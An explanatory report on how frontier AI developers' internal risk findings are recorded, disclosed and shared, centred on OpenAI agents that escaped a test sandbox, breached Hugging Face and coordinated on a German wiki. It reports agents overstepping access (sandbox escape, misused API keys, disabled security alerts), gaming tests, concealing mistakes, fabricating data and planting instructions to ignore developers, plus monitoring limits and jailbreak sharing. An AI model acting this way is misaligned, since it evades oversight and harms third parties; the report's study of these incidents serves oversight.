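# How risks found by frontier AI developers become shared knowledge that others can govern by

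## Why outsiders depend on developers to learn about frontier AI risks

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Before such a company releases a model, its staff usually spend weeks or months testing it and using it in their own work. In that time they may find a dangerous skill that nobody expected or dangerous behaviour that nobody asked for. At first, only they are in a position to know about it. Governments, rival companies, scientists and the public learn of the danger when the developer tells them or when someone outside the company encounters it.

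Outsiders can do little about a risk that a developer finds until they have a shared understanding of it, meaning an account they can examine, test and use. To make the risk governable, the account must also be precise enough for someone to attach a rule, a test or a duty to it. For example, a regulator who learns that models under test have reached the internet through the server that supplies their software can require companies to close or monitor that route. A general warning that advanced models may be hard to contain is too vague to base an enforceable rule on.

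### The basic terms

A risk is a possible harm together with its likelihood and severity, such as the chance that a criminal group will use a model to shut down a hospital's computers. A capability of concern is something a model can do that could help cause large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* gives the development of biological or nuclear weapons and offensive cyberattacks as examples. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software has such a capability even if nobody misuses it.

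Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes a minor but clear case. To obtain a citation, an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools as well as answering questions, uploaded files to the internet without asking the user first. Such behaviour is a nuisance in a weak model but becomes serious when the model also has a capability of concern.

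An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds. In one 2026 incident, Anthropic's models hacked into three organisations during testing. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In one that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them, according to the Hindustan Times (*‘Significant loss of control’*).

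There was still no consensus definition of "incident" in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which counts near misses as incidents. The definition matters because each law sets its own, narrower class of events that a company must report, and a near miss can easily fall outside it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models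 and datasets, looking for material that would help them pass the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July. The company knew by then that AI agents had carried it out, but not which model had powered them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July, an alert in OpenAI's research network led to an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI's staff connected the activity to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation. METR and Redwood counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

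Inside OpenAI, the first signs had appeared much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, which agents had improvised on the server that supplied them with software, and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a run of the hacking test and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the server had gone down, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, and the next day they reported the flaw to its maker, JFrog. Testing resumed on 7 July.

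OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. A developer can evidently hold evidence of a risk for six weeks without it reaching anyone who both understands it and has the authority to act.

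### What a developer can see and others cannot

Few outsiders will be better placed to investigate an attack by an AI model than Hugging Face was. Its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and used AI tools to reconstruct it in hours. They still could not tell whether the model was a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight one, which anybody can download and run. They learned the answer on 20 July, when Hugging Face and OpenAI compared records. Login credentials that OpenAI had found among its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face's own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI from the server name alone, but the link came from OpenAI's search of its own systems.

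Outsiders know least about a model before its release. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack abilities, which the company had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Outsiders cannot test a model they do not know exists. Some models are never released, including the one that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. A system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, normally accompanies a release, so an unreleased model may never get one.

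Outsiders would still depend on developers even if they had the finished model. After the attack, OpenAI's staff reviewed millions of records of earlier training and test runs. They found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. They also found that serious cases of forbidden communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. An outsider with only the finished model might have caught it cheating, but would have needed the training records to find out where the habit came from.

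ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* has a list of what OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to open to outside evaluators, as each evaluation requires:

- model checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in its training
- source code
- training and evaluation data
- monitoring systems and technical documentation
- conversations with the engineers and researchers who did the work

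METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Outsiders normally lack this access, and without it they can describe misbehaviour but will struggle to explain it.

Outsiders sometimes find incidents without developers' help. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had been writing to outside websites and that it had not disclosed the episode. The researchers could rebuild the deleted pages because the wiki was public and kept its edit history. Outsiders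 had no such access to the message board inside OpenAI. METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by large developers' agents, including escapes from test environments and falsified results, but nobody outside the companies can say what share of the total that is.

Even a government with legal powers may not learn much more than other outsiders. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but had admitted more than 80 to investigators. If those figures are right, the public had heard of about a third. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little beyond published material and redacted summaries,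 which would have left investigators with a total but few details. No court has tested these allegations. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson described OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident as extensive and transparent.

Several jurisdictions already require developers to report certain incidents. But Zaheed Kara notes in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of the recent incidents in other ways, through independent research and disclosures by developers, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. California officials held that the Hugging Face break-in fell below their reporting threshold, though OpenAI notified the EU.

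### The steps from a finding to a rule

A finding must go through seven steps before others can govern by it. Some of these steps may require a cross-sector body, an organisation in which at least two of industry, government, academia and civil society pool information or agree on rules about AI risk. One example is the Partnership on AI, whose partners include companies, universities and charities.

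1. Recording and disclosure. What did the model do, and should anyone outside hear of it? At this point only the developer can answer.
2. Sharing with competitors. Could the same thing happen with another company's models? The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, runs a channel for this among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
3. Warning those who must act. Who has to change something now, and what do they need to know in order to do it? Often it is a software maker such as JFrog or the operator of a platform such as Hugging Face.
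4. Reporting to governments. Must the developer notify an authority, and can the authority do anything with the notice? In Europe the recipient is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the rules for general-purpose models.
5. Checking by outsiders. Is the developer's account true, and is it complete? METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research do this work from outside government; the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments.
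6. Scientific assessment. What do the findings of many companies and researchers add up to? An international group of experts writes the *International AI Safety Report*, and a United Nations scientific panel on AI presented its first report in September 2026.
7. Thresholds and red lines. At what level of capability or risk must a safeguard apply, and what should nobody do at all? Developers set thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are their published policies on dangerous capabilities, and legislatures can set them in law.

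Real findings do not follow this order. OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog two weeks before it connected its agents with the attack, and the victim went public before OpenAI did. A finding can also stall at one step, and what the internal team saw in late May stayed at the first step until after the attack.

### Who knows, and who has an interest

The people who know most about a frontier risk also have the largest stake in how others describe it, and less is often known by those with little stake. This matters because the description does much to determine who has to do what.

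On 21 July OpenAI presented the Hugging Face attack as an unprecedented cyber incident and spoke of a "pre-release model". A week later it added that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. By September, OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the event mainly as a security issue and had since come to see models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. OpenAI quite plausibly simply learned more as it kept looking, but the later explanation is more awkward for the company because misalignment raises questions about how it trains its models, while a security failure calls for patches and better isolation.

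Others gave their own accounts of the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sees it as the predictable result of a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, and he wants an injunction and penalties against one firm. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and spoke of safety standards for the entire industry. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, took the attack as proof that AI safety needs openness and broad access to AI, which his company is in business to provide. All of them may be sincere, but each account suits whoever gave it, and only OpenAI had the records needed to check them.

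The body that writes the rules could bring in the developers' engineers, but this invites regulatory capture, the steering of rules or rule-makers toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. For example, a regulator with no engineers of its own might borrow some from the developers, and they might write a safety test that every developer already passes, without anyone having lied.

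Keeping the industry at a distance carries the opposite danger of academic abstraction, where a risk is described too generally, or from evidence too old or remote, for an engineer or regulator to act on. The UN panel, as the Hindustan Times reported, described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That definition is sensible enough, but it would have been little help to the on-call staff at OpenAI on 27 June, who had to decide whether an alert was reason to stop a test.

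OpenAI has written that decisions about the course of AI development should rest on evidence that outsiders can check for themselves, CBS News reported, but an analyst quoted in the same article noted that the company's new process for disclosing misalignment remains internal and voluntary. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR worked from more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI chose to share, and took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. METR's staff explain in a footnote that their work relies on good relations with developers, and that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

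## Recording a risk inside the company and deciding whether to disclose it

Until September 2026, OpenAI had no systematic way of deciding whether to publish misalignment risks that people inside the company had noticed. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its disclosures had been ad hoc and too rare. Staff had often held cases back until they could publish several together or put them in the system card of a new model.

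OpenAI published the new procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September 2026 with the first six reports. It is voluntary and covers only misalignment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate steps for triaging, investigating and externally reporting what the company classes as critical safety incidents.

### Noticing that something went wrong

A monitoring system can catch misbehaviour within minutes if its designers foresaw that kind of behaviour. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got past the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. An alert went off within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

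Unforeseen behaviour is harder to find. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes several ways of looking for it. Staff track how often monitors flag a model during training, and they watch agents that do real work inside the company. They also have other AI agents repeatedly change a model's task and surroundings to provoke misbehaviour. AI models search old ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, to check whether ChatGPT's behaviour was the cause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. The company paused access to the model and built new tests.

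Even so, OpenAI found some of its six published cases long after they happened. Models uploaded files to public websites in October 2025 and January 2026, but Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the discovery to 25 May 2026. At least three of the six cases share that discovery date, so OpenAI probably found them while searching old records. CTech reported that Maurice Chiodo, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, was particularly concerned by signs that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had detected incidents as they happened.

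### Flagging and triage

Any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). This is sensible because the first person to see odd behaviour may be an engineer who is maintaining a server. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether the case needs further investigation, The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

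Investigators ask what happened, what they still do not know, whether the behaviour affected anyone outside the company and whether to make it public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the three tracks on which they can put a case:

- Ready for disclosure: the case needs little more work, and OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
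- Minor investigation: the case needs more technical review, and OpenAI aims to publish it within 12 business days.
- Large investigation: the case is complex, which generally means that it involves third parties, and OpenAI has set no fixed deadline.

OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have counted as a large investigation (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). There are decent reasons for not setting a deadline in such cases, since the company may have to warn a victim first or wait for a software maker to fix a security hole. But without a deadline, OpenAI can delay disclosure longest in the cases that outsiders most need to hear about. It may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but has not promised to. A firm deadline for that notice, with details to follow when they are safe to publish, would remove most of the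 problem.

Reviewers also have to cope with sheer numbers. The load is easy to work out:

cases to review = number of runs × share of runs flagged

Suppose a developer carries out 500,000 test runs and its monitors flag 4% of them. Reviewing the 20,000 flagged runs at ten minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. If 500 of the runs contain serious misbehaviour and the monitors catch 450 of those, the other 19,550 flags are trivial or false, and reviewers go through about 43 of them for every serious case. Staff can shorten the queue by making the monitors less sensitive, but the monitors will then miss some of the 450 serious cases.

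The real numbers seem to be of this order. In *Scoop*, an Axios report of 26 September, Mills (2026) wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said that developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. The incident count includes both successful and failed attempts to get round safeguards, and some incidents come from tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Most were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies, so the count does not represent tens of thousands of incidents like the one involving Hugging Face.

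Mills also took a figure from the system card for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. Putting that figure into the formula would be a mistake, because Anthropic designed those tests so that the model could solve the task only by escaping. The rate in ordinary work could be far lower.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company's review had been slower than it would have liked. One reason he gave was that staff had to make sense of petabytes of agent logs (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*).

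### Choosing what to publish

OpenAI says it publishes a case because it may point to a problem other developers will meet as their models improve, reveal a weakness in safeguards or challenge assumptions about how models behave. When the importance of a case is unclear, the company leans towards publishing. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* reported that it also commits to publishing before it has fully explained or fixed the behaviour.

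Almost any odd behaviour could meet these criteria, which is a strength. But they are also open to interpretation, so a manager who would rather not publish can always argue that an incident taught nothing new. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

Each report covers what happened, any harm it did and how OpenAI discovered it, among other things. The six first cases were these:

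- An unreleased model from the Astra family inserted instructions into the summaries it wrote to continue its own work, including directions to ignore developers' messages. One told the model that it was "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots". OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol left itself instructions to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data.
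- A model looking for earnings figures in a California county searched public code for exposed API keys, which are credentials that let a program use a service. It used one without permission, still could not get the figures and made them up.
- Models uploaded files to public hosting sites to obtain an image search or, in the case mentioned earlier, a citation.
- Models working on separate training tasks used OpenAI's internal software repository as a message board.
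- Agents working together on a workbook uploaded it to a public hosting service, although their instructions were to use only local files.

Other developers can act on reports like these. A developer whose agents write summaries to continue long tasks now knows to search those summaries for planted instructions. It could have started sooner. OpenAI discovered the API key case on 25 May and published it 16 weeks later. Under the new target for a minor investigation, it would have published the case in June. The company has since published more cases. In one, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications.

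### The wiki incident

OpenAI wrote its framework after outsiders had published a case it had kept to itself. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who heads the non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching for signs of unauthorised AI agents, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. They found them on DSEwiki, the dormant German site for programmers. On 4 September, they and two colleagues published what they could reconstruct in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

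The agents had limited time to look up the answers to a series of questions, usually five, on the web. They were supposed to read web pages but not write to them. They discovered that the kind of request a browser sends to load a page could also save text to the wiki, and they made their first successful post on 24 May. At first they posted lists of useful links. On 16 June, activity jumped, and the agents began to message one another directly and cooperate to cheat. On 20 June, one of them posted a trick for getting round the sandbox's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it. When a moderator started deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

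Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents' edits stopped abruptly the next day, apart from some on 1 and 2 July. Another visit, from 33 such addresses, came on 26 June. The researchers infer that OpenAI found the message board and intervened. The timing makes this very likely, but the researchers had only the agents' posts and not their reasoning, which OpenAI holds. They also could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing.

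Published counts of the posts differ mainly because they cover different sites. SiliconANGLE explained that about 17,000 posts were on DSEwiki, and that the figure of about 18,000 also includes posts on PublicTestWiki, Uncyclopedia, Texteditors.org and other sites. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on DSEwiki alone, which is compatible with 17,000. None of these counts is final. The wiki does not keep very short edits, so a few deleted pages cannot be recovered. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) says the researchers soon added ten more websites to their report, and Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new finds pointed to activity both before and after the period they had first covered. Volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, but most of those sites have no confirmed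 link to any company.

OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, nearly 11 weeks after the first visit from its network. It explained that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to report in publications such as system cards, and that the wiki posts had looked to it like another instance of behaviour it had already documented. By contrast, it had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it quickly, as is normal for such incidents. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reported that OpenAI now thought it "past time" to set standards for sharing incidents as well as the general properties of models.

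This explanation has some merit, because a company that has described a type of misbehaviour does not obviously owe the public every example of it. But a general description of agents that cheat would not have let the wiki's moderator identify who was filling the site with messages, or led the owners of other quiet sites to check theirs. It is also doubtful that this was only a research matter, because the agents tried to exploit vulnerabilities in the wiki. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the activity a hacking attempt, though OpenAI disputes that description.

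Some people inside the company seem to have wanted to go further. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Four people told Reuters that attempts to widen the internal review had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had obstructed any investigation. The company also had an earlier opportunity to speak up. Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman, said that after the Hugging Face attack he and a colleague had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer.

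The framework came out 12 days after the researchers' report. OpenAI's staff now have a procedure for misalignment that does not look like a security breach, and no longer need to wait for a system card. But a second wiki incident would again involve a third party, and OpenAI would probably treat it as a large investigation, so it could still take 11 weeks to publish the incident without missing a target.

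### Anthropic's search of its old tests

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from misconfigured test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It disclosed them on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's public statement on Hugging Face. The incidents were months old by then, and Anthropic had started looking for them only because of a rival's incident.

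The comparison with the wiki incident is slightly too favorable to Anthropic. A break-in is a security incident on almost any definition, and OpenAI had also been fairly quick to announce a break-in. No one knows how Anthropic would have treated thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki. Still, other developers could copy what Anthropic did. When one company reports a new kind of failure, the others can search their old logs for it, if they have kept them.

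### When staff disagree with the decision

Fried and Sabin reported that an OpenAI employee who wants to disclose a case and loses the argument can take it to senior leadership. That may help if a middle manager was being timid, but it will help less if senior leadership wants the matter kept quiet. The employee can then drop the matter or take it outside the company, as Reuters' sources did, at the risk of losing their job or facing a claim for breach of confidentiality.

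Whistleblower laws are meant to reduce that risk. They generally forbid employers to punish workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to certain recipients. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is breaking the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

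An OpenAI employee who knew about the wiki would have struggled to meet either condition. Thousands of messages on a disused website do not endanger anyone's life. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. To get findings like this disclosed, a law would have to protect staff who report significant misalignment in good faith, even when the misalignment has broken no rule and hurt no one.

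Who receives the disclosure also matters. A newspaper can publish an employee's account but cannot make the company hand over its logs, so readers have only the two sides' conflicting accounts, as they did in the dispute over the role of OpenAI's lawyers. An authority with the power to demand records could settle such a dispute if it has staff who can understand them.

### Three kinds of record

A developer that decides to disclose a finding can put it in a system card, a periodic risk report on the company's models and safeguards, or a report on that single incident.

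| Record | Speed | Detail | Ease of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Waits for a model's release | Test results and safeguards for one model, with little room for single events | Good if the developer repeats the same tests on each model |
| Periodic risk report | Waits for the next due date | Broad, and can include models that only staff use | Good between periods if the method stays the same |
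| Single-incident report | Can follow within days of discovery | A full account of one event | Poor, because events differ and the developer picks them |

System cards work well for reporting known problems. OpenAI's cards for GPT-6.2, for example, include tests of whether agents bypass explicit refusals, mislead users about obstacles or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. System cards work badly for urgent findings and for models that the company never releases. A periodic report can cover unreleased models, but if a company publishes one every six months, a finding made the day after a report won't appear until the next one, half a year later.

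A developer can publish an incident quickly and also build a repeatable test from it, then report the results in every later system card. OpenAI already builds such tests when its auditing agents find a gap in its existing ones.

### Working out how often it happens

Readers cannot tell from the six reports how common misalignment is. OpenAI warned against using them to estimate this and said they did not cover every case it knew of, according to IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour*. The company chose them because they were instructive. If it publishes 12 next year, its models may have become worse, its monitors may have improved, or its managers may have become more willing to publish.

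OpenAI found 27 summaries with planted instructions, but the total number it searched is missing, so the rate is unknown. The rate would be an alarming 2.7% if it had searched 1,000 summaries, but fewer than three in a million if it had searched ten million.

To calculate an accurate rate, a developer has to count all runs of a given kind, including those in which nothing went wrong. It must also estimate how many cases its monitors miss, for instance by planting known examples and seeing how many the monitors catch. If staff confirm 30 cases in 100,000 runs and the monitors catch 60% of planted examples, the true number is nearer 50 and the rate is about 0.05%.

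Rates for two models may still not be comparable, because people give newer models different work. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by having each model continue a fixed set of real conversations from the same point, with identifying details removed. For agents, another model simulates the replies of the software tools. Every model's rate then has the same denominator. However, a model may recognise the simulation and behave differently. In one OpenAI study, models prone to reasoning about what a test was for heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the study's tests still tended to do better in real use.

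A record of no failures also needs to include the number of runs. A model that behaves properly in 1,000 independent runs could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%, because a model with that rate has roughly a one in twenty chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce about 1,500 failures.

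## Sharing the finding with competing developers

Anthropic began searching its old test records for break-ins on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's public statement on Hugging Face, and had found all three by 24 July. The earliest dated from April, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Anthropic might have found that one weeks sooner if a competitor had given it a hint in May or June.

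The obvious channel for such a hint was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and all six signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Other developers, including xAI and DeepSeek, are not members. In February 2026 the Forum announced plans to test information sharing with other frontier companies, and it was still working on this in May. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also hope to launch a separate standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

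### What members can share

The agreement is voluntary and narrow. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. One example is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. If one company's staff find that a model will write malware when they split the request into harmless-looking pieces, staff elsewhere can try the same trick on their own models.
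- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A company might pass on the internet addresses of a group that has tried to steal its model.
- Capabilities of concern cover model autonomy as well as hacking and help with weapons. A company might warn the others that its newest model can break into well-defended networks without human help.

A warning about a capability is useful to competitors because their own models may soon have it too. In June 2026 the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a committee of the US Congress that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used hacking test. But he also argued that the hacking skills of the newest models follow a long-standing trend and should not have surprised anyone (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If he is right, a developer that sees a dangerous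 skill first is probably only months ahead of the rest.

Misalignment has no category of its own. An incident in which agents fill a disused wiki with messages might count under model autonomy or as a flaw in intended functionality, but a member that did not want to share it could argue that it fits neither. The member could also withhold it without giving a reason, since sharing is voluntary.

### How the information moves

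Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum worked mostly with material its members had already published. It briefed researchers at other firms on several jailbreaks from Anthropic and on OpenAI's reports about people misusing its models. Members can now exchange unpublished findings confidentially, through what the Forum calls its legal and technical architecture. The exchanges are meant to involve the teams that build the safeguards.

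Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. For example, they may use it to test their own models, improve their monitoring or create training data that closes a known safety gap, but not to make a model better at writing advertisements.

Recipients also need to know which warnings to read first, because developers find many jailbreaks and most matter little. By November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had a public scale for rating jailbreaks that involve hacking. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compared it to CVSS, the system security teams use to score software flaws. According to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily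 an attacker can use it, and how easily someone could discover it.

Anthropic's earlier draft of such a scale shows how the scoring might work. Assessors add up four similar scores to reach a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. They may raise the result but not lower it. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak doesn't help the attacker and scores 0.

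It is too early to say whether the Forum's version will make warnings easier to compare. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. The announcement includes endorsements from executives at five of the six members, but no statement from Meta.

The text of the 2025 agreement is not public, so outsiders do not know whether the Forum's staff see what members send, whether a sender can stay anonymous, how long a warning usually takes, or what happens to a member that misuses one.

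### Why rivals hold back

Competition law restricts what rivals may tell one another and what they may agree to do. A developer that warns others about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model also reveals roughly what it will be selling in three months. If all six developers then postponed a release, a competition authority might treat the delay as a sensible precaution or as a cartel. An article in Lawfare argues that this uncertainty discourages cooperation on safety, and suggests that Congress create safe harbours or that regulators issue new guidance. An article in ProMarket raises the opposite concern, that the defensive coalition around Claude Mythos could become a front for an illegal cartel. It points to business review letters, through which companies can ask the US Department of Justice for its view of a plan in advance. Such a letter could address both concerns, because it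 would reassure the companies' lawyers and let an official check for a cartel.

The Forum has responded by keeping the agreement narrow and having its members' lawyers define what it covers. This seems to have been enough to get started, but more than a year after the signing, Meserole was still asking for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Export controls are relevant because they restrict the transfer of sensitive technical knowledge to other countries, and some developers have research teams in several countries.

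A private agreement can do less about liability. A written warning to five competitors is also evidence of what the sender knew and when. California's lawyers would presumably want to see any that OpenAI sent about its agents, and a promise of confidentiality between companies does not bind a court. The Frontier Model Forum wants lawmakers to ensure that sharing a finding does not by itself trigger a duty to report it, because it expects that companies would otherwise share less. It is probably right, but six companies could then know about a danger that no authority had heard of. The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to slides it presented at a US government workshop in May 2026.

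Trade secrets are a more manageable problem. Someone testing for a jailbreak needs the prompt but not the details of how the model was built, so the sender can usually leave those out. The limits on how recipients may use the information protect much of the rest, but they are hard to enforce because an engineer who learns how a competitor fixed a weakness cannot forget it when working on the next product.

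Embarrassment can also discourage a company from sharing a finding. Confidentiality protects the company from bad headlines, but the recipients are the firms it competes with for customers and engineers. A jailbreak causes little embarrassment, since every developer's models have them. It is more embarrassing to report that the company left a test machine connected to the internet and its model broke into someone's network.

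### What is known about its use

Almost all the evidence that members use the channel comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which they fund. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, reports that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts (questions that a student, a defender or an attacker might ask). In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms. In June Meserole told Congress that all six were party to the agreement and that the Forum had established the mechanism.

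None of these statements includes a number, a date or an example of a model that is safer because of the sharing. They would be true whether all six companies exchanged findings every day or one company had sent the others a few files. The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but it could publish how many warnings its members have sent, which would not help attackers.

The founders asked for secure channels among companies, governments and other relevant parties, but the agreement has so far covered only the companies. Meserole said that policymakers had had relatively little awareness of where hacking capabilities were heading, and he recommended strengthening existing channels.

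### Sharing to stop the copying of models

The best-documented use of the Forum concerns a problem that also costs its members money. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". It is normal for a company to distil its own models, but the three companies object when outsiders, especially in China, distil theirs in breach of the terms of service.

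A fuller copy of the report, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, relied on unnamed people for most of the details. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Pooling would help because a copier could spread its questions over accounts at three companies so that no single company notices anything unusual. The pattern might be plain once they compare records.

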